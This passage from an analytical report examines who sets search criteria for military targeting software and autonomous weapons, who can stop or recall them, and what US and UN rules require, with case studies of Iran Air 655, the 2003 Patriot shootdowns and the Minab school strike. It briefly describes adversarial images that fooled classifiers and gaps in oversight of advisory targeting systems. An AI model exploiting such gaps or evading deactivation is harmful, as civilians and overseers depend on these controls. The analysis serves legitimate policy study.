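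A system can also be wrong when its confidence score is very high. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 study for the Center for a New American Security, describes a 2015 experiment in which neural networks classified images as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, though people saw only static or wavy lines. A threshold of 0.99 would have accepted all of these classifications. The researchers had created the images to fool the networks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a military system makes such mistakes in ordinary use. In war, though, an enemy may also try to fool the system.

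### No-strike data and Palantir's check

No-strike data record places that forces should not attack, such as schools and hospitals. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes the Collateral Concern Check, a tool Palantir demonstrated at an exhibition in Washington. The software searches for civilian buildings within a chosen distance of a proposed target. It always searches the global No Strike List, a catalogue of certain civilian facilities. Commanders choose any other data sets, the distance, and how many times the check runs during the targeting process.

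Each choice affects what the check can find. Increasing the distance from 100 to 500 metres makes the search area 25 times larger, which in a city could return so many buildings that people stop reading the results. A short distance will miss a hospital just outside the circle, even if the blast could still damage it. If staff run the check once, days before the attack, it will not show a shelter that opened in the meantime.

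A Palantir engineer acknowledged to the magazine that the No Strike List can be out of date. The company therefore suggests adding phone-location data, recent photographs and video from social media, and material from aid organisations. Its AI can also search these sources for signs of civilians, and a user confirms or rejects each detection before it goes into the check. That analyst decides whether later users see a warning, and a hurried rejection could remove the only sign that people have moved into a building.

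An empty result may mean that there are no civilian buildings nearby or that nobody has collected data there. To tell the two apart, a commander would need to see which sources the software searched and how old they were. The check can help with the school that an old intelligence database still lists as a barracks, because the no-strike data come from a different record. If neither record lists the building as a school, the check will not reveal the error.

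David Deptula, the retired general, supports such tools but told the magazine that they wouldn't apply in a war with China. There might be thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and he expects the important ones, such as an invasion force at sea or a commander in a deep bunker, to be far from civilians. An anonymous U.S. defence official replied that speed makes the risk to civilians much higher, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. Deptula's argument is reasonable for ships in open water but weaker for another of his examples, cutting the lines of communication that run from Beijing, because roads and railways pass through towns. The search is also quick to run, so most of the delay would come from people reviewing its results.

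### What people can stop

Operators can stop one function, one platform or the whole system. Stopping a function might mean switching off a single target class, or letting a weapon keep searching but not attack. The Department of Defense directive calls for interfaces that give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. Stopping one platform makes sense if only that machine is faulty, such as a drone with a damaged camera.

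If the software is at fault, people may have to stop every copy. Scharre points out that soldiers rarely all make the same mistake, because people judge the same situation differently. Identical weapons share their flaws, and in similar conditions they may all fail in the same way. He therefore urges militaries to consider how much damage all the weapons of one type could do if they failed at the same time.

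Disabling only the function that failed keeps the rest of the system working. If an air-defence system mistakes an airliner for a bomber, its crew could disable automatic attacks on aircraft but keep them for incoming missiles. To do this, they have to know which function failed. If they don't, it is safer to stop everything that might be involved and restore it piece by piece, unless that would leave the crew defenceless in the meantime.

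### Noticing, deciding and transmitting

Scharre defines damage potential as the harm a system could do between the start of a failure and the moment a person can correct it. For an autonomous weapon, this depends on the warhead and the type of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel, and how long correction takes. Correction time includes the time people need to notice the error and decide to stop the weapon, and the time the command takes to reach it.

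In another invented example, a fault makes a system attack the wrong objects, one every two minutes. The operator notices after nine minutes, and a stop command takes one minute to arrive. If the operator may give that command alone, the system stops after ten minutes and five attacks. If headquarters must approve it first, which takes another 20 minutes, the system stops after 30 minutes and 15 attacks. The approval rule adds ten attacks, whereas an instantaneous link would shorten the delay by only a minute.

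A cap of three engagements would have stopped the system after three attacks, whether or not anybody noticed. Caps matter even more for fast systems. If this one attacked every ten seconds, it would carry out 60 attacks before the stop took effect, even if the operator could act alone. Scharre compares this kind of supervision to giving the passenger of a self-driving car a steering wheel to grab at high speed in dense traffic, and calls it "merely the illusion of control".

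Operators may take longer than nine minutes to notice the error. Scharre recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a repair tag hid one indicator light and another light failed. Trained operators took eight minutes to find that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to find that another was stuck open. A nuclear plant is far more complicated than most weapons, but the operators of both depend on instruments that may fail along with the machine. If an identification system labels a bus as a military lorry, the screen will show a successful attack on a military lorry. The operator needs another source, such as a second sensor or a call from troops nearby, to notice the mistake.

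Armed forces can shorten the decision to stop a system by settling it beforehand. A commander's standing orders can specify when an operator must stop the system, just as they specify when an officer may fire. For example, they could require a stop after one confirmed attack on the wrong kind of object. There is a good case for letting more junior people stop a system than start it, because an unnecessary stop usually loses only some time and perhaps a target, and a senior officer can reverse it. An unnecessary stop is more serious when the system is protecting people from an attack already under way. Operators who can stop such a system too easily may also do so by mistake or because the enemy has deceived them. Orders for defensive systems therefore have to be more specific about which functions an operator may stop alone.

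### When the link fails

If jamming blocks the stop command, only the limits that people built into the weapon or set before launch still apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers operations without communications both the strongest military case for autonomy and the setting with the highest risk of mistaken attacks.

Designers can make weapons respond to a lost link in opposite ways. Some, like the "last mile" drones that Wood and colleagues discuss, become more autonomous. Others could return to base, disable themselves or self-destruct. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft would accept timely deactivation, a built-in mechanism of this kind, or both. Under the U.S. directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within its commander's intended time and area must end the attack or ask an operator for further input. If jamming blocks that request, the weapon must end the attack.

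The obvious military objection to weapons that switch themselves off when they lose contact is that an enemy could disable them all with a jammer. A possible compromise is to let a weapon finish attacking an object that an operator approved before the link failed, but not choose a new one. This keeps much of the protection against jamming for "last mile" guidance. It does not help a weapon that has to search for targets beyond the reach of any link. For such a weapon, the protection has to come from the focus area, a time limit and an engagement cap.

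Scharre compares radar-hunting weapons that could all carry the same seeker and therefore the same flaw. The HARM flies for only about four and a half minutes, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. The Harpy has far longer to find one, and its users may be unable to recall it, but it can hit only one target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours, possibly cover thousands of miles, and keep attacking wrong targets until its missiles ran out. With the Harpy, users can limit the damage by launching no more, but if they have already launched 20, those could still hit 20 wrong targets.

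Commanders can't safely send their own troops or aircraft into an area where a weapon has stopped responding but is still active, even if it never attacks. Scharre compares this to laying a minefield by accident. With a time limit, commanders know when they can go back in, but only if they can trust that the weapon switched itself off.

### Who may restart the system

Restarting a system can be as dangerous as failing to stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed friendly aircrew in two incidents. After the first, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Army kept its launchers on standby so that an attack would need a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered units to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the change automatically triggered the attack that caused the second incident. The director either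 did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

A restart should therefore return a system to searching or tracking, and attacking should need a separate command. The person who gives the command should be able to see which targets are queued and which functions will resume. The same applies to a weapon that regains its link after jamming, because the situation may have changed while it was out of contact.

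Operators can usually judge whether to stop, because they can see the evidence of a wrong attack. People need to know what caused the error and whether somebody has removed the cause to judge whether a restart is safe. That takes a technical specialist who can vouch for the repair and a commander who accepts the remaining risk. The Department of Defense directive requires evidence before fielding that developers can reprogram an autonomous weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and further testing after changes. In combat there may be no time for reprogramming and testing, but a commander could still restart the system with the faulty function switched off, a smaller focus area and a low engagement cap.

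### Stopping and recalling advice

Ignoring an advisory system's mistakes is not enough, because a faulty system keeps adding false entries, and each one takes up the time of people who could be checking something else. The entries may also travel quickly. A Palantir representative told Janes, a defence publication, that the company's platform could send a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot would only have to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. It is hard to call a system merely advisory if one person has only a few seconds to reject its advice. The representative was promoting the company's product, however, and the example does not show how often armed forces work this way.

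Switching off the software does not withdraw the entries it has already sent out, so somebody also has to recall them. In the first invented example, the detector had issued 288 alerts, 198 of them false. The staff would not know which were false, so they would have to suspend and recheck all 288, including the 90 real targets. Commanders will resist this, especially during an operation.

If each entry shows the model version, threshold, image and database record behind it, staff can limit a recall to the entries that the fault could have affected. An outdated database record might affect a dozen entries, while a bad model update could affect every entry made since it was installed. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for the company's targeting software, advertises warnings about ageing intelligence and a log of the changes that users make to each target. Such a log helps to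 reconstruct the history of one target, but a recall requires tracing one fault to all the targets that depend on it, and the brochure does not describe that function.

Access rules can also hinder a recall. In the same software, an imagery analyst may see only the stages of the targeting process that concern imagery. There are good security reasons for this, but an analyst who discovers an error may not be able to see that the target has already gone to a pilot. The recall then depends on someone who has access to every stage and the authority to contact the unit carrying out the attack.

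False entries can also produce more false entries. If software flags people because their habits resemble those of known suspects, and one suspect is on the list by mistake, everyone flagged for resembling that person needs checking too. Developers may have added the wrong match to the training images for the next version of the model. Somebody has to remove it from that set before the system restarts, or the new version may learn the same mistake.

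## What national and international rules require

People have the duty to verify targets, but Article 57 doesn't specify who in an armed force should set the search criteria or have the authority to shut the system down. Governments have tried to address this with more specific texts. The United States has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and a UN expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting rules that all participating states could accept. Nearly all of this work concerns weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and very little of it applies to advisory software.

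### The Pentagon's directive

Ashton Carter, then the U.S. deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, points out that news reports often misread U.S. policy as a ban on autonomous weapons or a requirement for manual control. The policy requires people to judge how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which may then act by itself. The U.S. government said in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgment can vary between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon.

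This flexibility makes sense for a policy that has to cover both a ship's gun and a loitering drone, but it also means an investigator would struggle to show that a commander had exercised too little judgement. The directive's more specific requirements are easier to check.

Who sets the search criteria depends on the type of weapon. An operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. The armed services develop an autonomous weapon for an intended set of targets, and senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all give the first approval. For the second, the undersecretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need",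 though a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Senior officials in Washington decide the types of target, possibly years before a war, while commanders and operators decide the time and area of each attack. The Department of Defense wants the technologies and data sources in these weapons to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This would give commanders much of the knowledge that Article 57 seems to demand if the relevant personnel include the commander who launches the weapon, but not if they are only engineers at a test range.

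The directive's procedures for deactivating functions are meant for "trained operators", but the directive does not specify whether operators need a superior's permission to use them. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 and reproduced in the directive, also call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". These provisions do not guarantee that a stop command will work at a distance. If a weapon is out of contact, the safeguard is still the rule on attacks that go beyond the commander's intended time and area.

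Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, not people. These include systems that protect bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. They must still have an interface that lets operators switch functions off.

The same weapon can be semi-autonomous on one mission and autonomous on another. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the UN expert group, describes a missile that recognises tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a tank and fires at it, but it could be autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area without having picked out a tank. A weapon with both modes needs the same approval in the senior review as an autonomous one.

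The target an operator chose can also change during a mission. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. If it may, the drones determine which tanks those are, and the operator has selected little more than a category of target. Under the rule about commanders' intentions, a swarm that can no longer attack the chosen formation should arguably stop or request instructions.

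### The pending revision and the Senate bill

In 2026 a presidential memorandum on AI in intelligence and warfare ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The 2023 text was still in force when Just Security published its analysis, before the 90 days had ended. The article argues for keeping the directive's structure and clarifying how tightly a "specific target group" must be defined. It also raises the question of how the policy would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

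The memorandum's stated aim is to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in war, so the revision could loosen the rules as easily as clarify them. The secretary of defence must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but does not need Congress's approval. A large change in practice would not require new hardware either. Anduril, a U.S. weapons company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets themselves. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. That step depends partly on operating procedure, and a new policy could remove it from drones that units already have.

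Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed released a bill in June 2026 that would put much of the directive into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Pentagon to design these systems so that human operators "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" them if they behave in unintended or illegal ways. Its wording closely follows the 2020 ethical principle, but it adds illegal behaviour and gives operators the means to stop the system. It also calls for a "clear ability" to deactivate functions, which is harder to satisfy with written instructions alone than the directive's call for clear procedures.

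The bill would require much more supervision than the directive does. Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon the Pentagon deploys. This would rule out Horowitz's missile, whose seeker finds its own target after the enemy has cut communications, unless the secretary of defence used an exception. To do that, the secretary would have to determine that the unmonitored weapon is safer and more reliable for its intended use than alternatives under continuous human supervision. The Pentagon would then notify the defence committees, and any one of them could block the use by objecting within 30 days.

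In other respects the bill is weaker than the directive. It would exempt operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from all its requirements, including the deactivation requirement, whereas the directive exempts comparable systems only from senior review. The Patriot would probably be exempt under the bill. The bill would also assign the review to one undersecretary, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, and each approval would last three years.

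The bill does not say who should set the search criteria. Reviewers would check that the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They would also check the weapon's limits on time and area, a requirement worded almost the same as the directive's. A commander could still receive a list of target types that somebody else wrote. The bill has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

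### The UN draft of December 2025

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that states have never agreed on a protocol for autonomous weapons. In 2023 the convention's members told an expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which allowed governments to work on the content without deciding whether it would become a treaty.

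In its December 2025 draft, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems characterised a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still falls into this category if a person sets the target parameters. So a government couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that its soldiers had selected the targets themselves by choosing "tanks" from a menu.

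The draft based its measures for human control on a general statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of these weapons lawful. Those responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including through limits on "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Under this clause, a developer could write the target profile instead of the commanders, provided that the people who use the weapon know what it will attack and can restrict it. Another clause would confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

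States should also ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through machine learning during the mission. If a commander sent a drone to look for radars within ten kilometres for one hour, the clause would prevent the drone from extending its search to 30 kilometres on its own after finding none. The clause would allow small adjustments, though, and it does not specify who must intervene, so a technician could in principle approve a change without the commander's knowledge.

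The deactivation clause was looser, because its "and/or" allowed a self-destruct or similar mechanism instead of timely deactivation. It didn't define "timely" or specify who could order deactivation. A weapon with a timer and no stop command would have complied, even if the timer ran for a day and the operator noticed a mistake in the first minute. Armies that expect jamming would need an alternative like this, but the clause allowed it for every weapon, including those that stay in contact with their operators throughout.

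Most of these measures came under the word "should". The group also worked on the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

### What survived on 4 September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At the start of that week, paragraph 36 of the draft still contained all the human control measures. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement by Bonnie Docherty, asked states to keep the limits on targets, time, space and engagements, the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, and the assurance that only a human could change its "target and mission parameters". That draft was slightly stronger than the December clause, which did not mention target parameters.

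The final text kept the general structure. According to an automatic transcript of a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that the agreed elements characterise autonomous weapons and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. He said they also set out measures for exercising that control, reducing risks and holding people accountable. Italy's delegate added that people can exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly.

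Austria's delegate told the same meeting that "important paragraphs" were gone and that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The cuts removed references to ethical considerations and narrowed the text's scope from all international law to the law of armed conflict.

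Some of the other losses directly affect who controls a weapon's search. France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the elements missing from the report, and wanted experts to keep working on them. The clause may have been removed in the final hours. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey was still stating for the record on the afternoon of 4 September that paragraph 36D did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. Without the clause, a drone that extended its own search area could still breach the general requirement of control, but a government could more easily argue that it had not.

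Brazil regretted that the text no longer recognised a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. For an autonomous weapon, that prohibition would push users to keep search criteria narrow, because a broad profile over a large area makes effects hard to predict. References to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability are also gone. Developers create target classes during design, so a text that concentrates on use gives less guidance on the decisions that are hardest to correct later. Some of the text still applies before use, since in den Bosch described risk measures for various stages of a weapon's life.

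The deactivation clause probably remains in the final report in some form. France, Brazil, Mexico and Cuba all told the preparatory meeting what they thought the report lacked, and none mentioned deactivation. Human Rights Watch, which had asked states to keep the clause, didn't list it among the cuts either. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show whether the final wording is stronger or weaker than December's.

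Hours before the adoption, the chair went further than the December draft on one point by recording how the group understood its definition. Under this understanding, a weapon is classified by what it can do, whatever its makers intended. A "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon a category and it chooses the objects within that category, the weapon is autonomous. This matches the distinction in the U.S. directive, though the 2020 U.S. statement placed more weight on how people use a weapon. Colombia wanted future work to be based partly on the chair's explanations.

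The chair's explanation describes people in nearly the same words as Article 57, so a category that a developer wrote cannot count as a human selection of targets. This brings a weapon under the rules but gives a commander no standard for how precise the criteria must be.

| Text | Status | Who sets the search criteria | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. directive, 2023 | Pentagon policy, with a revision ordered | Operators choose individual targets or groups for semi-autonomous weapons; senior officials approve the intended targets of autonomous ones | Trained operators; a weapon must also end an attack outside the intended time or area, or ask for input |
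| Senate bill, 2026 | Proposal | Nobody in particular; reviewers check the selection logic | Human operators, with some defensive systems exempt |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Provisional text | Users, through limits on targets, time, area and engagements; the weapon may not change them significantly | Nobody in particular; a self-destruct or similar mechanism could be enough |
| UN elements, September 2026 | Agreed, not binding | People, through control and human judgement; France reported the limit on self-modification absent | Deactivation probably kept, on indirect evidence |

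### The Review Conference and the next two years

In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign organizations, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them members of the convention. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 members. The 70 members are a majority of the convention's 128, but starting negotiations requires consensus. The question went to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November.

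*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (AP, 2026) reports that, before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Instead, early on 21 November, the conference agreed that states would "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Anews reported that the expert group can recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

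Not all the governments that resisted a negotiating mandate object to human control. Russia told the September meeting that control over these weapons is important for compliance with the law, but that each state should decide the forms and methods of control. It saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and thought the weapons could reduce harm. Turkey opposed any step towards a binding instrument and denied that the agreed text created new legal standards. In its view, references to control don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I and would not accept that the agreed wording reflects customary law.

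The United States described the September report as a success. It wanted a multi-year mandate, more meetings each year and further work on how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information about their practices. AP describes both Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons, although activists blamed Russia for most of the obstruction in November.

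The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate for a binding instrument, and noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. It still wants the same bans and limits. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, said it amounted to putting the problem off for two years.

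Singapore made the most substantial argument for patience, telling the September meeting that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out of it. Austria answered that without common rules, national interpretations will multiply and undermine existing law. Both arguments have merit. A treaty that Russia and the United States reject would not limit their weapons, but it could still affect what other states buy and build and give them a common standard. The content matters at least as much as the legal form. Even a binding protocol would add little to commanders' existing duties if it had a vague deactivation clause and no limits on self-modification, whereas detailed measures might influence military practice even as guidance.

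### Why advisory systems mostly fall outside

The Pentagon's directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, or to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons. The UN characterisation covers only weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. Software that recommends a building to an analyst as a target meets neither condition, since it is not a weapon and cannot attack. UNODA's *What are LAWS?*, a guide by the UN's disarmament office, gives the example of a vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. It describes the AI as assisting a human who operates the system directly.

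Whether these rules cover a misclassification depends on how it leads to an attack. If an autonomous drone labels a school as a barracks and attacks, every text in the table is relevant. If a decision-support system puts the school on a target list and an officer approves the strike after two seconds, none of them clearly applies. The ordinary law of targeting still applies, as do armed forces' own vetting procedures and any conditions in the government's software contracts. But there is no equivalent of the senior review, and no specific duty to let somebody withdraw the system's recommendations.

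The Senate bill may not close this gap. Its reviews cover any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, but it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The bill defines neither "artificial intelligence capability" nor "semi-autonomous", so lawyers could argue about whether it covers a program that ranks targets. Its risk levels for AI capabilities are also a poor fit. Software reaches the higher level if it uses protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its designated mission. Harm to civilians is not one of these criteria, although the bill mentions it in the general rule for setting the levels.

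The Pentagon's ethical principles are broader than any of these rules because they cover the department's AI capabilities in general. Under them, advisory software should have well-defined uses, relevant personnel should understand it, and somebody should be able to disengage it if it behaves in unintended ways. The directive's requirement for senior approvals does not apply to such software, so control of it depends largely on how seriously each programme office takes the principles. In 2023 the State Department also issued a political declaration, which is not a treaty, on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024.

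Armed forces use software for maps, translation, logistics and weather, and most of it can affect an attack somehow. Rules for all of it would be unworkable, and a consensus forum that struggles to regulate weapons would struggle far more to regulate computers in general. These are reasons to limit the rules to weapons, but that limit is becoming harder to defend. According to Just Security, individual weapons are likely to become parts of larger networks, where most of the autonomy may lie outside the weapon itself. Extending the rules only to software that proposes or ranks targets would avoid most of the difficulty with maps and weather forecasts, and would cover systems that can put a school on a target list.

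## Investigations of mistaken attacks, from Iran Air 655 to Minab

Few written rules cover advisory systems, so most of the protection against a false match comes from the procedures of the armed force that uses them. Inquiries into mistaken attacks describe in some detail how such procedures fail. In 1988 a U.S. warship shot down an Iranian airliner, in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in 2026 U.S. missiles hit the school at Minab. The questions in each case are what the system was looking for, who had decided that, who could have stopped the attack, and why they didn't.

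### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the U.S. cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracking, computers and missile guidance. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the U.S. military's investigation, could compare the system's recordings with the crew's testimony.

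Aegis tracked the aircraft in range, and the crew decided what each one was. The system did not identify the airliner as a fighter. The crew first labelled it unknown and presumed hostile, because Iran's air force shared the airfield at Bandar Abbas with civil airlines. The rules of engagement set the criteria for firing. The United States had revised them after an Iraqi missile attack killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark* in 1987, and the new version stressed that a captain need not wait to be hit. Captain Will Rogers had to use the aircraft's course, height, identification signals and failure to answer warnings to judge whether its pilot meant to attack.

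Two of these indications were wrong when they reached Rogers. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radar signal with a code. The recordings show the airliner sending an ordinary civilian code, but an operator reported a military one associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the operator's equipment had probably stayed pointed at the airfield after the airliner left and picked up a military aircraft there. Crew members also called out that the airliner was descending towards the ship, but the recordings show that it climbed throughout and was above 12,000 feet when Rogers fired.

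Fogarty's explanation was that once the crew had heard "F-14", the stress of being in a gun battle led them to interpret later data to fit that identification. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to attack. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so he relied on what others read out from smaller displays. The review recommended considering a change to the large screens. Some later analysts point to a fault in Aegis, which had changed the airliner's track number during the encounter and reused the old number for another aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about that other aircraft. If that happened, the system's design contributed as much as stress did.

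Rogers could have stopped the attack at any time before he turned the firing key. His superior had agreed to it on condition that he warn the aircraft first. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about half that distance. One officer said it might be a commercial flight. A sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. Most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, concluded that the aircraft was no threat.

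Although the recordings were right and the crew was wrong, letting a machine decide would not necessarily have saved the airliner. The machine would also have needed criteria, and a rule to attack any presumed hostile aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would have destroyed the same plane.

The inquiry was also limited because the U.S. military was investigating itself. Admiral William Crowe, the military's most senior officer at the time, did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian waters. The findings about the aircraft's altitude and transponder codes are more reliable because they rest on the recordings. Without the recordings, investigators would have had to rely on the accounts of sailors, several of whom sincerely remembered the aircraft diving.

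### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot case, the computer made the wrong identification and the crew accepted it. On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot classifies what it tracks largely by how it flies. It misidentified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so threatens the battery itself.

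A British board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, traced this to the classification criteria. Developers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. Broad criteria made sense for a battery that might face any of those missiles, but nobody had narrowed them for this war.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because of a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another unit and saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have. The board found that Patriot crews trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their exercises covered generic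 threats and included little on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another battery killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18 after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The order to bring launchers to "ready" triggered the attack, so nobody had deliberately decided to fire. In the Tornado case, people had at least a little time to refuse.

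In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor exchange of information between air-defence units, and the largely automatic way of operating. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each attack. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. If a system mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, and every flight passed within its range, it would produce about four false alarms over the campaign, against nine real attacks.

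The board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, was concerned that more control helps only if operators can contribute judgment of their own. A crew that has learned only which buttons to press can do little with more time to look at the screen. Hawley urged the Army to rethink how much it left to automation and to train crews to a much higher standard.

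### How the school at Minab stayed on the list

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the U.S. and Israeli war against Iran. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October. The most detailed account of it is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials who took part, and they describe an accumulation of small failures.

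The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but in 2016 they show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. According to Just Security, the watchtowers were also removed, three public entrances were opened and the walls were painted blue and pink. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

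The target record was not updated when the building changed. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the U.S. military's main target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an automated replacement is years behind schedule, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. In 2020, Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system.

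An analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 but recorded them in one of the tools not connected to the target database. According to a letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), which summarises press reports, reviewers looked at the site several more times in later years and the database still did not change. A connection would have carried the analyst's remarks to the planners, but its absence cannot be the whole explanation, because the later reviews also failed, for reasons nobody has made public.

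The age of the images does not fully explain the mistake either. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images that old would date from around 2019, when commercial images already showed the walls and the football pitch. Either the officials' images were older than reported, or they showed the school and nobody recognised it.

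Senior officials set the targeting criteria for Minab. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and Central Command made the Revolutionary Guard's navy a high priority. An enemy naval base is an ordinary military objective, so there was little wrong with the category, but this building no longer belonged to it. Central Command entered the site into Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, under its old classification, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day.

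### The checks before the strike

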